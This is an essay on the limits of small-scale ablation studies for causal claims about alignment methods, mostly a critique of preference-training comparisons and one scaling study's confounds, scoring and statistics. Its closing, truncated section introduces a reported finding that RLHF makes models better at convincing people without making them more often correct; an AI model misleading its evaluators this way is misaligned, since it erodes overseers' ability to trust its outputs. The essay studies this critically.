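# How far small-scale ablation studies support causal claims about alignment methods

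## What an ablation study can show

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system, leaves the rest as it was, and compares the two results. In machine learning, the system is usually a training recipe, the data, algorithms and settings that together produce a model. The term comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He wanted such experiments because, then as now, engineers designed each component of a system but nobody could tell from the finished system how much each one added to its performance.

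Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, relies on ablations for most of its claims about why a method works. For example, a team testing whether a new kind of training data makes a model more honest trains one model with the data and another without it, measures the honesty of both, and attributes the difference to the data. These models are typically far smaller than the ones people use every day. The team therefore has evidence about one change to one training recipe at one model size, but readers want to know whether the result holds more broadly.

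### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

In pretraining, a network that starts with random weights is trained to predict an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet suited to practical applications. The next stage is midtraining, a term developers used loosely until *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offered a working definition. It defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and the final stages, usually with more specialised data (code, mathematics, instructions) mixed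 into general text. Midtraining is shorter than pretraining and typically longer than the fine-tuning that follows. For example, the 32B model in the fully open set described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on a midtraining mix of 100 billion, then on another 100 billion that included long documents.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The later stages use judgements of the model's answers, and there are several alternative methods for doing this.

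In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. PPO, a standard algorithm for this last step, samples answers from the model, makes those that scored better than expected more likely, and limits how far a single update can move the weights. GRPO replaces PPO's separate estimate of the expected score with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts this average from each answer's score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks with checkable results. A program compares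 a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code, and the result is used as the score.

Real pipelines use these methods in sequence. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a larger pipeline, in which a 501-billion-parameter model went through pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, two stages of midtraining, and four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 graphics processors.

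Developers can apply an alignment method at any of these points. They can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, add documents at midtraining, write example refusals for SFT, or change what the reward model favours. Their choice affects what an ablation can show. If a team adds documents at midtraining and measures the model straight after SFT, it can't tell whether a long run of reinforcement learning would have erased the effect.

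### Two kinds of ablation

The standard ablation removes part of a method, but researchers also count replacing or altering a part. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems plan ablations, uses this broader definition in its instructions. Dropping the SFT stage and swapping PPO for DPO are both ablations.

"Ablation" also refers to a way of studying what goes on inside a trained network. The researcher sets the signals in some component to zero (or to their average, or to their values from a different input) and checks whether performance drops. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a region of the brain gives a clue to its function. Such experiments have their own pitfalls. For example, Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way to write the code switches off the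 wrong thing.

Switching off a component of a trained network tests whether the network uses it. Most claims about alignment methods rest instead on recipe ablations, which leave out a training step to test what that step produced. These take far more compute because they require training a second model for comparison. Huang's main experiment, on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small, ran in under 200 seconds on one ordinary processor, while a recipe ablation can occupy a cluster for days.

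### A difference between two averages

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write down the quantity that a recipe ablation tries to measure. Call the recipe ψ, the change *a*, and the outcome *y*, which might be a score on a standard test. The effect of the change is

E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

or in words, the average outcome of the recipe with the change, minus the average outcome of the same recipe without it. (The symbol ∅ stands for "no change".) Since ψ appears in both terms, the effect belongs to the change and the recipe together. Put the same change into a different recipe and the number may be different.

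The formula uses averages because training involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and the answers the model samples during reinforcement learning. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with somewhat different scores. The ideal experiment therefore trains many models with the change and many without, but many real ablations train only one of each. If changing the seed alone moves a score by two points, a two-point gap between two single runs is almost no evidence that the change had an effect.

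Chance is an easier problem than confounding because more runs reduce it. A confound is a difference between the compared runs, other than the part under study, that could also explain the result, and repeating the runs does not remove it. Suppose a team adds 10,000 examples of honest answers to its SFT data and the model becomes more honest, but the model also trained for longer. To separate the effect of the honest answers from the effect of longer training, the team would have to add 10,000 neutral examples to the comparison model's data.

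Unequal tuning is a less visible confound. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that researchers too often proposed many tweaks at once without proper ablations, so that readers could not identify the source of the gains, and that sometimes a single tweak was responsible for all of them. One of their examples came from language modelling, where researchers had credited elaborate new network designs with a series of improvements that actually came from tuning. When Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned the settings of old and new designs with equal care, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

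Internal validity is whether the change under study caused the difference in this particular experiment. König and colleagues argue that controlled ablations normally secure it by design, because the researcher decides which runs get the change. Confounds are hard to avoid when researchers instead compare models that other people have already released, because newer models have both newer architectures and newer training data, which developers increasingly fit to the standard tests. Controlled ablations do have this advantage, but only if the researcher varies one thing at a time, and the published comparisons in the LSTM case had varied two.

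Substituting a less expensive experiment can also unintentionally change the question being studied. To learn what some documents do in pretraining, a researcher may fine-tune a finished model on them because repeating pretraining is impractical. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Fine-tuning typically shows the model the same documents several times, whereas pretraining shows most of them once, and the model soon forgets much of what it saw early in training. Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate how much private text a pretrained model leaks. The comparison may be sound, but it measures the effect of fine-tuning on the documents rather than the effect of including them in pretraining.

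### Here, in general, and for the stated reason

A hypothetical team trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. In half of its experiments, the example refusals give no explanation, and in the other half, each includes a short explanation of the harm. In testing, the models trained with explanations comply with 12% of dangerous requests, and those trained without them comply with 20%. The team writes, "Explaining refusals makes models safer because they learn the principle behind the rule."

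That sentence contains three claims that authors often fail to distinguish. One is that the explanations changed the result by eight percentage points in this model, with this data and this test. The ablation supports this claim directly if it has enough seeds and no confounds.

Another claim is that explanations make models safer in general. This claim depends on transfer, which means that an effect found in one setting also appears in another. König and colleagues use the older term external validity. The experiment covers only one setting, so support for transfer has to come from repeating the ablation under different conditions or from some reason to think the conditions do not matter. König and colleagues count a small model as a valid stand-in for a large one only if the effect is equal in both. A weaker standard would do for many decisions. For example, a developer choosing between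 two datasets mostly needs the one that works better on the small model to also work better on the large one.

The last claim, about why the method works, can be false even if the other two are true. Refusals with explanations are longer than bare refusals, so training on them gave the model more refusal text. That extra length, rather than the reasons given, may explain the result. The team could test this by replacing each explanation with equally long text that gives no reasons. If compliance with dangerous requests stayed at 12%, the method would still be useful, but the claim about why it works would be wrong.

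An ablation can show that a component improves performance without showing why. Batch normalization, a widely used technique, rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of those signals to drift as training goes on. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the inventors never defined the term precisely, that later work suggested the explanation might be mistaken, and that other authors kept repeating it as established fact. An ablation that removed batch normalization would have shown a loss of performance whether or not this explanation was correct. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, though they also ask for more of it.

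### When parts interact

Even the modest claim, that a change made a difference here, is harder to put into a number than it looks. Take a recipe with two optional parts, A and B, and suppose that training all four combinations gives these scores:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50 | 52 |
| With A | 52 | 64 |
| Effect of A | +2 | +12 |

Two parts of a recipe interact when the effect of one depends on the presence or level of the other. In the table, adding A to the baseline raises the score by 2 points, while removing A from the full recipe lowers it by 12. A researcher who ran only the first comparison might well drop A as not worth the trouble, while one who ran only the second would call it essential. Both experiments are clean, but they measure the effect of A under different conditions, first without B and then with it. If the parts acted independently, the full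 recipe would score 54. It scores 64, and the extra 10 points come from the combination. Averaging the two effects gives 7 points, which matches neither result.

The most common design in published ablation tables removes one part at a time. The resulting losses need not add up to the total gain, so they can't be read as shares of it. *UniSD* (2026), for example, presents a five-component recipe for training a model on its own outputs. The full recipe raises the model's score on a science question set from 81.5% to 85.0%, a gain of 3.5 points. Removing the most important component lowers the score by 3.5 points, the entire gain, and removing each of the others lowers it by 2.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2 points. The five losses add up to 8.6 points, well over twice the gain. This can happen only if the components depend on each other, or if chance accounts for a good part of the smaller losses.

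Parts can also overlap, so that one compensates when another is removed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested design choices on an 8B model learning mathematics. They first added each option to a baseline, then combined the best ones and removed them one at a time. Some choices raised the model's eventual ceiling considerably when added to the baseline, but removing single choices from the finished recipe mostly left the ceiling close to where it had been. Anyone who saw only the removals would have concluded that few of the choices mattered. The two rounds are not perfectly comparable, though, because the first began with runs of around 4,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) and the second used 16,000.

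A factorial design, which tests every combination of parts, would settle such cases, but the number of runs doubles with each added part. Two parts need four runs and ten need 1,024, not counting repeats with new seeds.

A moderator is a property of the model, the data or the pipeline that an effect depends on. Model size may be one, because a method might help a 7B model and do nothing for a 70B model. A moderator stays fixed within a single experiment, so it causes problems only when someone applies the result to a setting where its value is different.

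### Why the models are small

Ablation studies are run at small scale mainly because larger ones take too much computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82.2% went to development (ablations, failed runs and searches for good settings) and the rest to the runs that produced the released models. For midtraining, the development share was 97.5%.

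Ablations also cost far more on larger models. Ettinger and colleagues report that the last stages of training for the reasoning model, DPO and RLVR, took about 10,000 GPU-hours at 7B and 97,000 at 32B. A careful ablation of those stages, with five seeds with the change and five without, needs ten runs. At the $2 per GPU-hour they use, testing one change would cost roughly $200,000 at 7B and $1.9 million at 32B. Few academic groups could pay even the lower sum, which is why many ablations use still smaller models, shorter runs or a single seed.

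The 32B reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. A team with dozens of decisions to make cannot wait that long for each answer. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then applied it to the 32B model, so developers infer from small models to large ones when building models, as academics do when studying them.

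Researchers outside the large companies also cannot ablate the training of commercial chatbots, because they have no access to it and see only the text the chatbots produce. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, add that companies revise these products under the same name and run them with hidden instructions and filters. For example, after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, their performance at recognising prime numbers in June differed by up to 60% from what it had been in March. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, stay fixed. Outside researchers therefore mostly study alignment in a few open model families, such as Qwen and Llama, at whatever sizes they can afford.

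### Scale, data and implementation

A finding from one of these experiments has to survive three kinds of change before it says much about the models people use.

The most obvious limitation is scale, because results from a small ablation may not hold for larger models or longer training. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that perform better with a small computing budget can perform worse with a large one. They attribute this to methods differing both in how fast they improve and in the level at which they stop improving, so a method that leads early can later be overtaken. Ettinger and colleagues found another problem while building their tests: small models can score no better than random guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. An ablation may then show no effect simply because the questions are too hard for the score to change. The Olmo team instead measured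 how much probability the small model gave to the correct answer, which changes well before the model starts getting answers right.

Training data can change an effect just as strongly. König and colleagues cite several groups who found that formulas for predicting a large model's performance from small ones hold only if the mixture of pretraining text stays the same. Outsiders do not know that mixture for most open-weight models. Michaelov and colleagues warn that test material in the training text can drastically change a model's behaviour, and a researcher who has only the weights may be unable to tell whether the training text included any.

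Implementation means the details that a short description of a method leaves out, such as the code base, default settings and numerical precision. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and small rounding differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Khatri and colleagues switched the final layer to higher-precision arithmetic in both programs, the ceiling on the share of problems solved rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three ways of normalising the reward, a choice on which published algorithms differ, gave similar results. Someone comparing two algorithms across two code bases could easily credit one algorithm with a gain that came from a difference in numerical precision.

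## Comparing preference-training algorithms from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Replacing one training algorithm with another is among the most common ablations in alignment research, and researchers have argued at length about the choice between PPO and DPO. DPO takes less compute and is easier to run because it needs neither a reward model nor new answers generated by the model during training. By early 2024, many of the strongest results on academic benchmarks came from DPO, while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used reward models and PPO.

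### The dispute over DPO and PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, set out to explain this mismatch and concluded that PPO was the better algorithm. Their ablations show that they could easily have concluded the opposite. On introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks, a 34B model solved 38.6% after SFT, with five attempts per problem. Ordinary PPO training cut that to 18.0%. The team then rescaled PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each answer was, used larger batches, and let the reference model (the copy that keeps PPO from straying too far) slowly follow the model in training, which raised the score to 44.4%. An iterated form of DPO scored 34.2%, about 16 points above ordinary PPO and 10 below the improved version.

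The result also depended on model size. On the same problems, the improved PPO scored slightly below SFT at 7B (29.4% against 30.0%), above it at 13B (36.4% against 33.7%) and well above it at 34B.

DPO was just as sensitive to the rest of the training setup, even with the loss function unchanged. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of safer and less safe answers. When they applied DPO after general instruction training, the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Extra SFT on safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own newly labelled answers raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO.

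Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated an early OpenAI experiment that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and listed more than 20 details that someone reproducing it has to settle. For example, many programs use the same marker for the end of a text and for the blank padding after it. Training then ignores both, so the model never learns to stop. The team ran PPO at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters with four seeds each. Two of the 1B runs reached higher rewards than the others, but their summaries ran words together, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. A researcher who used only one seed could have got either kind of run.

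One of the ablations was also confounded by summary length. Rescaling the rewards within each batch lowered the share of summaries that the judge preferred, but it also made the summaries shorter, and the judge tended to favour longer ones. Among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without the rescaling.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the largest comparison by number of runs, testing 17 algorithms in more than 3,500. Each algorithm had the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. PPO finished in the middle. A 2B reward model scored its answers above the SFT model's 54% of the time on summarisation and 57% on a test of helpful and harmless dialogue, compared with 62% and 67% for DPO. The ranking also depended on the task. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, tied for first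 place on summarisation with 66% but lost to the SFT model on dialogue, with 48%. These figures are rough, since using only 200 prompts for each gives a standard error of about 3.5 points before any other source of error.

It is unclear why the two teams disagree about PPO. Spangher and colleagues used a 2B model and a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, so "DPO" refers to different procedures in the two papers. They also describe ablations on the open Tulu models, in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, and larger reward models and better preference data also improved results. None of this work isolates how model size affects a ranking of many algorithms. Xu and colleagues compared only a few methods at different sizes, and Spangher and colleagues used a single size for their comparison of many methods.

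### The DPO and SimPO losses

DPO has inspired dozens of variants, most of which alter its loss, the quantity that training reduces. One of them, SimPO, is central to the next experiment. Both methods train on a prompt *x* with a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*. Write π(*w*|*x*) for the probability that the model in training gives to the winning answer, and π₀(*w*|*x*) for the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The DPO loss for one pair is

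−log σ( β · [ log( π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*) ) − log( π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*) ) ] )

Each logarithm inside the square brackets measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability compared with the reference. The difference between the logarithms is positive if training has favoured the winner over the loser. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and −log turns values near 1 into a loss near 0. Before the first update both ratios equal 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The constant β scales the difference, so with a smaller β the model has to move further from the reference before the loss becomes small.

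The DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so a model can minimize it while favoring an answer nobody rated. Xu and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose a model can give three answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and the data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. The loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, however the model divides the rest. A model that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore minimizes the loss. PPO rules this out because it penalizes departures from the reference model across every answer the model might give.

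Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. Their loss is

−log σ( (β/|*w*|) · log π(*w*|*x*) − (β/|*l*|) · log π(*l*|*x*) − γ )

where |*w*| and |*l*| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer has a low probability simply because it is long. Dividing by the length gives an average per token and removes that handicap. The margin γ asks the winner to lead the loser by a set amount rather than merely to lead.

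Meng and colleagues ablated both parts on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares chat answers, with a correction for length. On a Mistral 7B base model that they had fine-tuned themselves, the full method won 21.5% of comparisons. It won 11.9% without the length division and 16.8% without the margin. They repeated the ablation on Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, with newly generated preference pairs. Removing the length division again lowered the win rate substantially, from 32.1% to 19.1%, but removing the margin lowered it by only 1.2 points. The margin's benefit therefore depended on the starting model, the data or both.

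SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on this test in all four of the paper's main set-ups, which used 7B and 8B models. Each method was tuned separately because the best learning rate differed between methods and strongly affected the scores.

### One code base, four model sizes

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in a single code base and completed about 240 training runs. The core experiment compared eight of them on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. All the runs used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The whole project took about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $705 at $3 an hour, so almost any research group could afford a study of this design.

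Training started from Qwen's instruction-tuned models rather than its raw pretrained ones. It used the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and testing used the set's 1,319 test problems. Most of the methods are offline, meaning that they learn from answers prepared in advance. These include SFT, DPO, IPO, SimPO and KTO. KTO learns from answers individually labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, learns from answers that it generates during training. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved and omits two other versions of GRPO, which did much worse.

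| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SFT is the best offline method at 1.5B parameters and SimPO the worst, but the two swap places at 7B. Li calls this a complete ranking inversion driven by model scale and advises practitioners not to rely on results from models of 3B or smaller when choosing an algorithm for a 7B model.

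The spread in scores also depends on the task. At 1.5B, scores range over 19.3 points, from SimPO at the bottom to SGRPO at the top. When Li tested five of these models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, the range shrank to 0.54 points, with SFT highest at 27.0% and DPO lowest at 26.5%. Li also notes that the order changed, with SimPO rising from last to second, but this means little because a score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the whole range.

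All these models were trained only on GSM8K, so the MATH result may mean that training changed little beyond how they handled GSM8K-style questions. Tests of general reasoning are consistent with this interpretation, since every trained 1.5B model's average was within 0.3 points of the starting model's. The experiment cannot rule out that algorithm choice matters far more on MATH for models trained on MATH.

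### Did model size cause the reversal?

The 7B runs differ from the smaller ones in training method as well as size. Li updated all the weights (full fine-tuning) for most of the smaller models. The hardware could not handle this at 7B, so Li used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA, rather than size, could therefore have caused the reversal. To separate the effects of size and LoRA, Li also trained the 3B models with LoRA and presented the results as a 2×2 factorial, with two sizes and two training methods.

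The reversal is a change in the gap between SimPO and SFT, so that gap is the number to follow across the design:

| SimPO minus SFT | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −11.5 | not run |
| LoRA | −11.1 | +9.4 |

The table has no result for full fine-tuning at 7B, the most important of its four cells. Among LoRA runs, the gap changed sign between 3B and 7B. LoRA made little difference at 3B, but the table can't show whether it made a difference at 7B. If LoRA and size interact, full fine-tuning at 7B might have left SFT ahead. Li concedes in the body of the paper that the missing runs prevent a full separation of LoRA from scale, but argues that LoRA is an unlikely cause because it had no effect at 3B. The abstract omits that caution and describes the role of scale as confirmed by the factorial.

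In the original runs at 3B, SFT scored 18.04% (238 of 1,319 correct) with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and SimPO scored 6.90% (91 correct) with both. Two different ways of training would rarely produce identical scores in two comparisons out of three. The matches may be a coincidence, but they would also occur if the LoRA setting had failed to take effect in one set of runs. The paper does not discuss them.

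The 7B models may also differ from the 3B ones in the length of their training runs. SFT took 14 minutes at 1.5B, 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B. The 7B model is a little over twice the size of the 3B model but took about 27 times as long, even though LoRA normally makes training lighter. A longer training run could explain this, but so could memory-saving measures.

The training data is a more basic confound. The preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers, while SFT imitated the reference solutions that come with GSM8K. Comparing SFT with SimPO therefore changes both the loss and the training text. The reference solutions are the same for every model, but a 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems writes much better answers than a 1.5B model that solves a third. SFT may have fallen behind at 7B mainly because the model had little left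 to learn from the reference solutions, rather than because of the loss function. Running SFT on the winning answers from the preference pairs would test this.

Li did use the same data for DPO and SimPO, so the comparison between them is cleaner. But Li ran both with β = 0.1, which is normal for DPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. β has a different effect in each loss. In SimPO, the winner clears the margin only if its average log-probability per token exceeds the loser's by γ/β. In the four main set-ups of Meng and colleagues, this ratio is between 0.12 and 0.8, so the winner's tokens must be on average about 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable as the loser's. With Li's values (γ = 0.5, β = 0.1), the ratio is 5, so they must be on average about 148 times as probable.

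A model can hardly reach that target on ordinary text, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart well past the intended margin. This may be why SimPO did so badly on the smaller models, although the same setting did no obvious harm at 7B. Either way, the low scores at 1.5B come from running SimPO with an unusual setting. Li writes that the DPO variants used their published default settings, but the β listed for SimPO is inconsistent with this. Giving every method the same settings has the same weakness as the unequal tuning that misled researchers in language modelling, because a value that suits one method can make another perform badly.

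### Strict and flexible scoring

Li's oddest results are for the 3B model. The starting model solves only 10.7% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than the 1.5B model, because of the scoring rule. Strict matching accepts an answer only if it follows four hash signs, as it does in GSM8K's own solutions. Flexible matching accepts the final number however the model presents it. Under flexible matching the 3B starting model scores 62.9%, so it usually found the right number but failed to write it in the expected form.

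Whether training helped the 3B model depends on the matching rule. SFT raised its score by more than 7 points under strict matching, but under flexible matching every trained 3B model with a reported score did far worse than the starting model (44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO). The strict 3B scores mostly measure formatting, so they are poor evidence of how model size affects the value of an algorithm. Two of the factorial's three filled cells rely on them.

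At 7B, Li reports the gap between the two rules for each method. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points above its flexible score, and SFT's is 3.9 points below. Subtracting 4.9 from SimPO's 85.8 gives 80.9, and adding 3.9 to SFT's 76.4 gives 80.3. The lead of 9.4 points shrinks to about 0.6. The full scores in the paper's appendix confirm this, apart from rounding:

| 7B model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
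| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO leads SFT by 0.68 points, or nine problems out of 1,319, which is well within the test's error. SimPO also drops from first place to fourth, and DPO takes the lead. Li attributes the inversion at 7B to format compliance and takes SimPO's positive gap as a sign of exceptionally well-formatted answers. If formatting drives the inversion, the headline result is mainly about how models learn to present an answer and is much weaker evidence of how well they reason.

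The flexible scores also need care, because a looser rule would not normally give a lower score. The code of XTuner, a training toolkit that scores GSM8K with a similar pair of rules, suggests how this can happen. Its strict rule matches the hash signs and a number, while its flexible rule takes the last number in the text. A model that gives the correct answer in the correct form and then writes another number therefore passes the strict rule but fails the flexible one. If Li's scoring worked the same way, SimPO's positive gap suggests that the model often kept writing after its answer, so its flexible score would understate how many problems it solved.

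A fairer comparison might use the higher of each model's two scores, which is 85.8% for SimPO, 85.0% for DPO and 80.3% for SFT. SimPO then leads DPO by less than a point and SFT by 5.5 points, about halfway between its leads over SFT under the strict and flexible rules. The best measure would count a problem as solved if either rule accepted the answer, and anyone should be able to compute this from Li's released outputs.

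### Twenty variants with five runs each

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5B parameters with five seeds each. Li found that none of the other versions significantly outperformed the original, and only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concluded that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

Failing to find a difference is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected a real one. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the standardised difference *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual runs. Li states that five runs per method give 80% power to detect a *d* of 0.8 or more.

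That figure is wrong by a wide margin. With five runs per method and the usual 5% significance level, a standard *t*-test reaches 80% power only when *d* is about 2.0. At a *d* of 0.8, its power is about 20%, and reaching 80% would take 26 runs per method. Li also used a stricter threshold. Making 19 comparisons at the 5% level can be expected to produce about one false alarm, so Li divided 5% by 19 and required a *p*-value below 0.26%. This correction is reasonable, but it raises the detectable *d* to about 3.4.

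DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across five runs. If another variant's scores varied by a similar amount, the test could reliably detect a difference of nearly 8 points but would miss most smaller ones. Few people would expect a change to the loss function to add 8 points, so the experiment was unlikely to identify a better variant even if several existed.

ORPO, which combines a preference term with ordinary imitation of the winning answer, scored 53.9% on average against DPO's 49.8%. The difference of 4.1 points has a *p*-value of 0.013, which is below the usual significance threshold but above the corrected one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 points, and widens to roughly −2 to +10 after the correction. Even if ORPO's true advantage were exactly 4.1 points, an experiment of this size would fail to confirm it more than half the time. The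 result leaves open whether ORPO is better than DPO on this task. An advantage would not be surprising, since SFT, which is pure imitation, was the best offline method at this size.

Other work supports the broader idea that most variants add little. Meng and colleagues tuned eight other methods on chat tasks and found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over it. The exception was SimPO, which did best in their tests but worst in Li's.

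### Repeated runs that were not repeats

The calculation above assumes that five runs with different seeds were five separate experiments, but Li discovered after running the study that this was false for much of it.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so the order of the training examples is often the main source of randomness. Li's code set that order with PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which has its own seed. That seed defaults to 0, and Li's code did not change it. Every supervised or preference run therefore saw the same examples in the same order, whatever seed Li had chosen. The arithmetic was also deterministic, so runs that differed only in seed ended with identical weights. For example, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

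Li reported the bug, fixed it and repeated part of the work. At 1.5B, Li ran SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO three more times each, and the results table above uses the averages of these new runs. The order of the five methods stayed the same, but some scores changed considerably. SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, with individual runs between 36.9% and 41.1%.

Li lists fewer repeat runs at 3B, with two seeds for DPO and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO. Two of these five scores (16.45% for DPO and 6.90% for SimPO) exactly match the scores from before the fix, so they may be the old runs. The other DPO run scored 12.43%, about 4 points lower.

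Li reports no repeats at 0.5B or 7B. The claim about the reversal depends on the 7B results, so it is based on one run per method. Li lists the 7B scores for SimPO, DPO and SFT with a spread of ±0.0, but this is a result of the bug and doesn't measure how stable the scores are.

The study of 20 variants also appears only in its original form, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. For 12 of the variants, all five runs finished with exactly the same loss. Li had the models always choose the most probable next token, so identical training should produce identical test scores. Yet every variant's scores have a spread of at least 0.6 points, and the paper does not explain why.

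The verdict on ORPO depends heavily on how much DPO varies between runs. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in the variant study but 0.61 in the repaired runs. With the smaller figure, ORPO's lead would be nearly seven times the typical spread between runs and would have passed even the corrected threshold.

The repaired runs also provide some evidence against the claim that no variant beats DPO. IPO's three runs scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, all above DPO's three, which scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. By chance alone, all three IPO runs would outscore all three DPO runs one time in 20, so this result is suggestive at best, but IPO also led by 2.6 points in the variant study.

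### What survives

The results at 1.5B are the best supported. Each method had three genuine runs, and the differences between methods are mostly larger than the variation between runs. The worst SGRPO run beat the best SFT run, the worst SFT run beat the best IPO and KTO runs, and the best SimPO run was 7 points below the worst run of any other method in the comparison. Flexible matching ranks the five offline methods in the same order, at least in the original runs. The choice of algorithm clearly changed GSM8K scores within this code base and with these settings, but SimPO's last place still needs a retest with a β from the recommended range.

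SimPO's rise from worst to best disappears under flexible matching, where it trails DPO at all three sizes with reported scores, by 6.8 points at 1.5B, 2.4 at 3B and 4.0 at 7B.

A smaller reversal, between SFT and DPO, does hold under both scoring rules. At 1.5B, SFT led by more than 5 points under either rule. At 7B, DPO led by 7.4 points under strict matching and 4.7 under flexible matching. The flexible gap is 62 problems, about three times the standard error of such a comparison, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs might explain it, because each 7B score comes from effectively a single run, but a 10-point swing between the two sizes would be large for chance alone.

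Something about the move from 1.5B to 7B therefore probably changed which of the two methods worked better. Model size could be the cause, but so could the switch to LoRA or the improving quality of the self-generated answers that DPO learned from. Li's advice to test an algorithm at the size where it will be used does not depend on which explanation is right. Settling the causal claim that scale itself reversed the ranking would require full fine-tuning at 7B, several working seeds, and SFT on the same answers as DPO, but those runs are missing.

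## A finding that RLHF teaches models to mislead, and the missing text in its prompts

Most doubts about Li's comparison concern differences between the runs, such as LoRA and the training text. A fault shared by every run is harder to notice because comparing the runs doesn't reveal it. One such fault affected the well-known finding that RLHF makes models better at convincing people but not more often correct.

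### The claim and its three settings

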